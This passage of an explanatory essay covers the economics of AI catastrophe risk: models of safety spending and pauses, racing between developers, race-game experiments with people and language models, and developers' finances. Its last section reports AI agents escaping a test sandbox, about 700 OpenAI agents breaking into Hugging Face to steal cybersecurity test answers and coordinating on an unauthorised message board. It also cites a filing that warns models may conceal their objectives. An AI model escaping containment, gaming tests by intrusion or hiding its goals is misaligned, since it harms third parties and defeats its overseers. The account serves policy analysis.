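Jones left safety research out of that model but took it up in a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). There, Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI in any case and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it less dangerous. US government agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's share of a year's national income (about $85,000).

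Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of a year's output, much of it because people stayed at home to avoid a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. He does not claim this was the right amount to give up, but it shows that people do give up a lot of income to avoid risks smaller than those many experts attribute to AI.

Even if people are willing to pay a lot to reduce the risk, the money may achieve little. In his main case, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, and no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5%. Spending a whole year's national income would lower it to 0.75%. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Counting just one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of national income a year.

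These inputs are guesses, so Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income a year, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or the spending did little to reduce it. For example, spending would not be worthwhile if the starting risk were 0.1% and the other inputs were unchanged. The case for a large safety budget therefore holds under many assumptions about the danger and the value of life, but it fails if safety research does not work.

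### Danger that comes with time and danger that comes with progress

The effect of slowing down depends on what causes the danger. *Hazard* is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or about 11%. Over two years it is about 21%.

One argument for putting growth first is that it can make the world safer. If the danger comes from living with a technology that society has not yet learned to control, getting through that stage in one year instead of two cuts the risk almost in half. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have developed this argument most fully. In their model, greater consumption makes the world more dangerous, but richer people also spend a larger share of their income on safety because they value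 additional consumption less. The world passes through a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend what safety requires, and faster growth can shorten that period. As Growiec and Prettner describe the model, however, humanity survives in the long run only if the share of output going to safety rises towards 100% quickly enough, so growth does not help a society that neglects this spending.

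If the danger comes from each advance instead, going faster does not reduce it. Training a system with unknown properties is risky whether it happens this year or next, and the total risk depends on how many such systems people train. Delay can then help by giving people time to learn between advances. Jones summarises a related point from Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), that it can be best to adopt a technology later when it could do irreversible harm. People can't correct such harm afterwards, so they have to learn about it beforehand.

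### A worked example of safety research first

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines both kinds of danger with safety research in a model of a single AI company. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts when AI has fully automated software engineering and stops when it beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Throughout this period the company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. The hazard at any moment is

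(danger per month + danger per advance × speed of advance) × *e*^(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The danger per month comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and the danger per advance comes from moving to a stronger one. Both grow as the models improve. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion, and it keeps protecting later models.

Gan takes the starting judgments from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Half of the computing power goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. In the final month the hazard rate reaches 1.20 per month, which would give a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a full month.

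Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, which is about a 4.8% monthly chance of catastrophe, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12-month limit represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the danger from operating the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. The promises therefore look feasible, but no policy can keep both if safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes.

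One policy that can keep them is to do the safety research first. For 12 months the company stops improving its models and spends all its computing power on making them safe. Its stock of chips keeps growing, doubling its computing power every six months in this scenario, so by the end of the year it has four times as much. It can then follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether some other policy would succeed.

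At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At the productivity Gan assumes, it leaves 2%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and all of that loss comes in the first 30 months, when they receive nothing. The model also assumes that computing power keeps doubling during those months, which would make it 32 times as large by the end. A company with no sales would need somebody else to pay for that growth.

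The AI Futures Project judged that the risk at full speed was 75% and that a stricter safety regime would lower it to 40%. Gan interpreted that regime as a 12-month pause and calculated that, to produce this improvement, a month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. That figure is derived from two opinions, since nobody has measured how far safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

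In surveys, AI researchers give lower median estimates of the risk, from 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, and the regulator tightened the ceiling in proportion, the same policy would lower it to about 0.6% by the same arithmetic. Customers would still lose 13% of five years' services, but the risk would fall by about nine percentage points instead of 67.

In Gan's basic scenario, the best time to pause is at the very beginning, because early safety knowledge protects every later model and pausing while models are weak is less dangerous than pausing once they are strong. A 12-month pause at that point, with capability research moved into safety, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Bostrom favours a late pause, but he expects safety progress to be much faster once the final system exists, and his pause keeps that system out of general use. If Gan instead assumes that safety research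 becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best pause starts in the tenth month. The risk is then 27%, only slightly lower than the 30% for a pause at the beginning.

Slowing down can also increase the risk of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, a company that advances more slowly takes the same dangerous steps and spends longer with dangerous models in use. In one of Gan's examples, limiting capability research so that the period lasts 30 months instead of 18 raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The governance-first case for delay therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which is unknown, as does the case for a large safety budget. Better evidence would also reduce the services lost to caution. A regulator who could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes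 could keep both promises by giving up 4.1% of five years' services instead of 13%, though the risk would then be 8% rather than 2%.

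## Why competing developers go faster than they would together choose

A regulator who could set the pace for everybody would only have to weigh danger against delay, but a frontier developer also has to think about its rivals. It expects to win business from them if it arrives first, so part of what it gains by speeding up is their loss. Its speed also adds to the danger of a catastrophe, but the developer counts only its own loss and ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals and everyone else, which is the *hazard externality*. If it also expects its rivals to press on, slowing down looks like a way to lose the race without making the world much safer.

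### A race in one small table

Suppose two developers in a market worth 100 points each choose whether to race or pace themselves. If they move at the same speed, each expects 50 points, but if only one races, it expects 80 and the slower one 20. Each developer that races also has some chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves everybody with nothing. If that chance is 10%, a developer that races alone expects 80 × 0.9, or 72 points. If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and each expects 40.5 points. These numbers are invented. Because they leave out any benefit of getting AI sooner, the two developers together would always do best by agreeing to pace themselves.

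| | Each racer adds a 10% danger | 50% danger | 70% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races, one paces | 72 and 18 | 40 and 10 | 24 and 6 |
| Both race | 40.5 each | 12.5 each | 4.5 each |
| Best reply to a rival that paces | Race | Pace | Pace |
| Best reply to a rival that races | Race | Race | Pace |

If each developer that races adds a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is better whatever the rival does. It yields 72 points instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and 40.5 instead of 18 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and end up with 40.5 points each, when they could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that races alone gains 22 points, while its rival loses 32. Thirty of those are lost market share, and the other two are an externality from the added risk of catastrophe. Counting the public's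 losses in a catastrophe would make the externality far larger, but neither developer counts them.

If its rival paces, a developer does better by racing only until the danger reaches 37.5%, where 80 × 0.625 equals 50. If the rival races, racing remains the better choice until 60%, because a developer that holds back alone loses most of its market and removes only its own share of the danger. Between 37.5% and 60%, each developer wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Two companies with the same interests and beliefs about the danger could therefore end up racing or pacing, depending on whether they trust each other.

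### More competitors and more resources

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) gave an early formal account of such a race. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and a team can get ahead through skill or by skimping on safety. At the model's Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its own choice alone, adding teams can increase the danger, as can more enmity between teams, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

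*Racing to the precipice* also finds, surprisingly, that the danger rises as the teams learn more about each other. For example, a team that discovers a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in precautions could decide the race, whereas a team that doesn't know its position has no such reason to cut them.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When the pool is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. They also find that above a critical market size, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms keep racing.

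A simple example shows how firms can rationally join a race that they expect to leave them worse off. Suppose five firms are racing, the race has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and each firm values a safe victory at 100 and a catastrophe at −200. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 50. A firm with a one-in-five chance of winning expects −90. If it drops out and the other four carry on just as dangerously, it expects −100, so it stays in. All five would be better off if none of them raced. As Dziuda put it in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms that would suffer the catastrophe anyway "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

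This would explain why company heads might warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A firm caught in this race would sincerely want a rule that bound its rivals too. It might also want the rule to protect its market, which is the regulatory capture Sacks suspects, so we cannot tell from the model what any particular executive intends.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on the danger depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make the outcome safer when there are few competitors, because each firm can do more safety work, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Fewer firms would then control AI, which is the outcome Zuckerberg fears most and which the model does not include among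 its dangers.

### When rivals might hold back without a rule

Companies watch each other and can change course, which a model of a one-off choice between racing and pacing leaves out. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would restrain themselves without government involvement.

The model has a *safety threshold*, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. The threshold rises at a steady rate, but more slowly than the capability of a firm racing at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the most capable AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

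The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the profit growth that firms would give up by slowing down. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If both firms slow to the speed of safety progress, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one slows, it gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival takes some of its business. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, a firm gives up 0.5 if both slow and 1 if it slows alone.

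Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger as a constant hazard, set so that a race starting at the safety threshold has the same value as in the model. In the example, if this hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either would do better by breaking away. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable. Above 1, pacing is stable but constant racing is not. The small table follows the same pattern, with thresholds of 37.5% and 60%.

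In the middle range, a firm cannot bring about pacing just by slowing down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns a little less than if it had raced throughout (0.3396 against 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit). The same slowdown succeeds if the rival responds by pacing once it has caught up. Pacing also requires the leader to wait while its rival catches up, which its shareholders might find hard to accept.

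Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier. But if capability is already far above the safety threshold, pacing can fail even when the danger is high. A leader that pauses at that point gives up growth while it waits and still faces danger from its existing AI systems for a long time, so it may prefer to keep racing. The model is therefore least encouraging for people who think safety research is already far behind.

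A promise is also harder to keep when others cannot check it. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis adds a delay before rivals can see a firm's progress. A firm can use the delay to race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. In the middle range of danger, pacing then holds only if the delay is short enough. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a company, could shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example. METR's work at Anthropic would do this only if the evaluators could tell rivals what they found before a lead became decisive.

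When companies can see each other's progress and respond to it, cheating on an agreement becomes less profitable. This appears to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result that information is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose their precautions once and for all, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much they gamble. Transparency is therefore most useful early, while a company that discovers a broken promise still has time to catch up.

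### How much slower a common rule would be

A *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor at once, removes the need for trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference such a rule would make. It adds rivals to Gan's earlier model of a single company, in which the period before AI outdoes top human experts lasts 18 months at full speed.

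Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Building such models earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all three stand to gain.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
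| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

To explain the gap between 18 and 69 months, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard for a developer to accept it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points makes up for receiving profits a month later. A developer deciding alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it requires three times as much, 0.75 points. It also worries about losing the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. The total is about 8.3 points, or 33 times what the developers would require together.

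How much of the gap between racing and the common rule is due to the contest for the prize, and how much to the hazard externality, depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap and makes the contest look much more important. If each developer is instead first made to count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two forces strengthen each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

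| | If the danger at full speed is 75% | If it is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At the lower level of danger, the hazard externality is therefore slightly more important on average than the contest for the prize. Sharing the prize would weaken the contest, while making developers pay for the danger they cause would reduce the externality. Which policy is better depends on a risk nobody has measured.

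These percentages rest on an assumption about how companies behave, not a measurement of it. Gan assumed that developers racing at full speed spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how strong the contest had to be to make them do so. A year's lead over two level rivals would have to raise a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. That increase seems plausible, but Gan derived it from the assumed spending. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no contest of any strength produces that spending, because delayed profits and the hazard externality alone would push developers past the assumed speed. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are in that range.

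The figure of 69 months needs even more caution, because computing power keeps doubling in this model too, and somebody would have to pay for almost 3,000-fold growth over that time. The rule with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. The 69-month pace suits the three developers, but it isn't the best pace for society because it doesn't account for the customers who would wait for better AI or the people outside the industry who would suffer in a catastrophe.

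### What happens if one developer slows down

If OpenAI or Anthropic took up Sacks's dare and slowed down alone, it would help only a little in Gan's model. If one developer cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. If the prize is small compared with what every surviving developer receives anyway, the rivals may even respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

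Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are more optimistic. According to UChicago News, they find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. Gan's developers also slow down in response to a large cut, so the disagreement is mainly about how much competitors would slow down and what makes a commitment believable. An executive's announcement would probably not be believable, since the company would gain by breaking its word.

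Spending more on safety without limiting speed has a similar weakness. Suppose every developer in Gan's model had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. They would put all the rest into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, whereas the same safety effort under a common rule would reduce it to 4%. More productive safety research also leads developers to race faster, because they trade some of the extra safety for speed. This cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before.

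His other way of slowing the race is more surprising because it involves no limit. If every developer published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Research by one developer would also move all of them forward together, so each developer would have to count all the danger its research added for the group. This would remove the hazard externality too, and the developers would choose the same pace as under a common rule.

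Real publication would fall well short of this. A company that publishes after a few months keeps its lead for those months, and it can withhold some research. Foreign rivals can also read the findings. Gan defines catastrophe as AI escaping human control, so the analysis leaves out the risk that someone uses published research to cause harm. Some companies release finished AI models for anyone to download, but this differs from publishing research because it need not reveal how the company made the model.

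### Why a smaller disaster might not help

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a serious but survivable accident may not frighten developers into slowing down, although many people expect it to. It considers two players who are close to deploying AGI. Whoever deploys first takes almost the whole prize, but if the system turns out to be misaligned, both suffer equally. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect a player's choice between going first and going second, because the harm to that player is the same either way.

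Suppose deployment costs 1 unit, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 10 in a catastrophe. Going first is better than going second if the prize is worth more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. But deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds (1 + 0.2 × 10)/0.8, or 3.75. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A player facing a prize of 2 expects to lose 1.4 by deploying first, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose 2 by coming second. If each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe instead of 10, the region stretches from 1.25 to 26.25, so greater danger doesn't restrain the players and only makes their behaviour more destructive.

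A smaller disaster might convince both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but this would not raise the threshold for going first above 1.25, and could even lower it. Suppose each player believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Each then sees deploying first as a way to protect the world from its rival's system. This belief lowers the threshold to 0.625 if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 5, and to zero if it would mean a loss of 10, so the players who most feared disaster would hurry the most. Tan thinks such a warning would help only if it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose.

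Tan suggests sharing the prize. In the example with a catastrophe costing 10, promising the loser 40% would raise the threshold from 1.25 to 6.25, the point at which somebody who cared about both players would deploy. Tan's other suggestion is to make a developer put up a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To achieve the same result, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player, and Tan accepts that no company could afford this if the catastrophe were global ruin.

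The argument has two weak points. Developers could also learn from an accident that their systems are less likely to be safe, and under Tan's formula this does discourage them. If the chance of safety fell from 80% to 40%, the threshold would double to 2.5. More importantly, the danger cancels out only because one player's restraint does nothing to reduce it. In the small table, a developer that paced removed its own share of the danger, which is why racing eventually stopped being the better choice. If the catastrophe were equally likely whichever developer held back, a developer would compare 80 points with 20, each multiplied by the same chance of survival, and would race at any level of danger short of certainty.

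This is also where Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can still keep capability at a safe level, and greater danger gives them a reason to do so, whereas Tan's players have reached the point where somebody is about to deploy. A result from Abraham, Kavner and Moon's 2025 RAND model supports Fudenberg and Koh. Tan reports that cooperation becomes stable in that model once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, and attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND players choose before the race begins. If both sides are right, fear of catastrophe can restrain developers early in the race but not near the end. Tan similarly expects inspections to calm the race while everyone is far from AGI, but thinks they might set off a final sprint once a lagging developer saw that its rival was nearly there.

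### How people behave in a race game

All of these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play such a race instead. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and told each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine.

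The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split them if they were tied. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had made that choice, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, two players who always chose safe development would average 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development would average 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Participants still often chose unsafe development in all three groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They had also predicted that people with a greater taste for risk, measured in a separate task, would choose unsafe development more often, and this prediction failed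 too.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest was imitation. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Being behind also seemed to matter. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind.

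The result about falling behind gave the paper its title, but it is fragile. It was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. By the same estimates, the effect reversed among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, who were slightly more likely to repeat it if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect. The evidence that people copy a rival's risks is considerably stronger than the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

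The experiment also tests only part of the theory. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, so there was no hazard externality. Every participant had a rival, so the results cannot show whether competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. They do show that people can keep taking risks when the danger is high enough to make mutual caution far more profitable, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would be expected to respond to that danger.

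### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the game, each in 60 positions across the three levels of risk. People had chosen unsafe development in 56% of the first five rounds. The models' rates ranged much more widely.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
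| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its sequences of moves were unlike most people's. People also varied far more than runs of the same model did. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when it was 90%. Given the payoffs, this was much closer to the best strategy than the human participants' choices were.

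Telling a model that the executive it was playing had a strong appetite for risk, instead of a strong aversion, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. They did not run the full test on the seven models in the comparison, so it is unclear how well those models understood the game.

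The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The formal models predict that danger increases steadily with the number of players, which did not happen here. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this is weak evidence against those models.

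These results are weak evidence about how frontier developers behave, because developers answer to investors, customers and regulators, talk to one another, and make decisions over months with far more than points at stake. The results may be more relevant to AI agents that companies trust with commercial decisions, since a sentence in the instructions could determine how much risk such an agent takes. Neither team compared players who have a rival with players who have none in a game where one player's accident ruins both. Researchers would need that comparison to find out whether competition itself makes people or models less careful.

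## How profit and investment bear on safety decisions

Participants in the race game had only points at stake, but a frontier developer has money at stake, most of which it has promised to others. It raises capital from investors who expect growth, commits much of it to chips and data centres years ahead, and must then sell enough AI to cover the bills. Holding a model back for more safety testing delays the revenue the developer needs to pay those bills on time.

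### Paying for compute in advance

Anthropic's finances show this most clearly, because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. A simultaneous private sale brought the total to $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), up from $965 billion in May.

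Even that much money covers only a small part of what Anthropic has agreed to spend. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the compute commitments in the company's prospectus at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion of the new money after fees. Together these sums would pay for 31% of the commitments, so customers, lenders or later investors will have to supply the other $550 billion or so.

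Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. At that rate, $800 billion is almost 12 years of revenue, so the commitments make sense only if sales keep growing very fast. Revenue had risen 45% in three months, a pace that would more than quadruple it in a year. Mowshowitz still calls this a poor quarter, and attributes it largely to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful relative to its rivals'. If he is right, a developer that held back its best model while others released theirs could expect to lose business within months.

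Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment, has offered financing to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November, according to Zinner. Google, which competes with Anthropic through DeepMind, bought about $10 billion of shares, and in return the further financing Anthropic could request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. When Anthropic expands, these companies sell more to it and their shares in it gain value, so they would lose on both if it slowed down.

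Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI had committed to spending $1.4 trillion on data centres by 2033 but had raised about $64 billion. OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus in June. Its advisers then told Altman that the company could list sooner at a lower price or wait until 2027 for a valuation of $1 trillion, and he refused to accept less than $1 trillion, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Quartz (2026). Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor with a large stake in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13% on news of the possible delay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn*. OpenAI had still not listed by early December, and EconoTimes reported that it had reduced its target for a private valuation to $1.25 trillion.

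Large technology companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft pay for AI partly with money from their established businesses, but Epoch AI's projection suggests that even the largest may now need to borrow.

### What a delay costs investors

PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) valued the company at $852 billion in July, 34 times its annualized revenue of $25 billion. Investors pay that price only because they expect much more revenue later.

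Shareholders have much less to fear from a delay that binds every AI developer than from one that lets rivals take their company's customers. Suppose that in five years, when growth has slowed, OpenAI is worth eight times its annual revenue. For investors to earn 10% a year, its revenue must grow almost sevenfold by then. If a common rule slows every developer and OpenAI reaches that revenue a year late, its investors still earn about 8% a year. But if OpenAI slows down alone and ends up with half that revenue, they lose a fifth of their money. The valuation multiple and the 10% return are made-up figures, but the comparison holds for a wide range of numbers.

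Bills for compute make a delay expensive even if all AI companies delay together. Spread evenly over the eight years from 2026 to 2033, OpenAI's reported commitments would cost $175 billion a year, seven times its annualised revenue in July. If a rule held back OpenAI's revenue for a year, the company would need a very large loan or permission to postpone its payments. A workable agreement to slow down may therefore need the consent of chip makers and data-centre owners as well as AI companies.

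### What Anthropic told its investors about catastrophe

Companies must describe their risks before selling shares in the United States. Anthropic's description runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Much of it covers ordinary risks, such as losing key staff (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). But Anthropic also warns that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

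Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out unusual passages from the filing. Anthropic acknowledges that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern. It warns that misaligned models could undermine the research it increasingly leaves to them, including safety research. It also expects it may become less able to measure its models' alignment, because they have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives.

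Anthropic adds that a catastrophic incident could be too large for any insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, to cover. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so once the company has run out of money and insurance, other people bear the remaining losses, which are the hazard externality in financial terms. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people who aren't investors, and thinks AI companies should produce a second prospectus for the public.

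Unlike those who found the warnings extreme, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to look like a normal company. He also reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

About a month later, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As the models of competition show, a company can want to win a race and also want a limit on everybody's speed. But if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic sold shares based on a plan that its chief executive wants the law to restrict, and the investors who bought them have a financial reason to hope that any such law is weak.

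Critics sometimes accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the company's June appeal for a coordinated slowdown came days after it filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic gave up little by making the appeal, since it made any slowdown depend on its competitors agreeing and on a way to enforce it. Sacrifices the company makes when its rivals make none are better evidence of its intentions.

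### When release dates meet safety warnings

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test its new models rigorously. The following spring, members of its safety team felt pressured to rush through a new testing procedure so that GPT-4 Omni could launch in May, according to three people cited in the Sun Journal. Before those tests began, the company had already invited staff to a party celebrating the product.

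Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Fortune (2024) that of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at the company, about 16 remained by that August. He thought his colleagues were individually giving up as OpenAI turned towards products. The departures left fewer specialists to object when a launch date looked too early, but they do not show that commercial pressure drove people out, because people leave jobs for many reasons and Kokotajlo is a persistent critic of OpenAI.

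A more serious case followed in 2026. In late May, OpenAI noticed that models under test were escaping from their *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, The Decoder reported.

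*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms published on 26 August. METR, one of the two firms, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, not just the one or two previously believed to be involved. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026). METR had already urged AI companies to log such misbehaviour systematically and to have independent investigators look for the causes of the worst cases.

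Nobody was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. He fears what a similar but more capable group of agents could do. In September he thought that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

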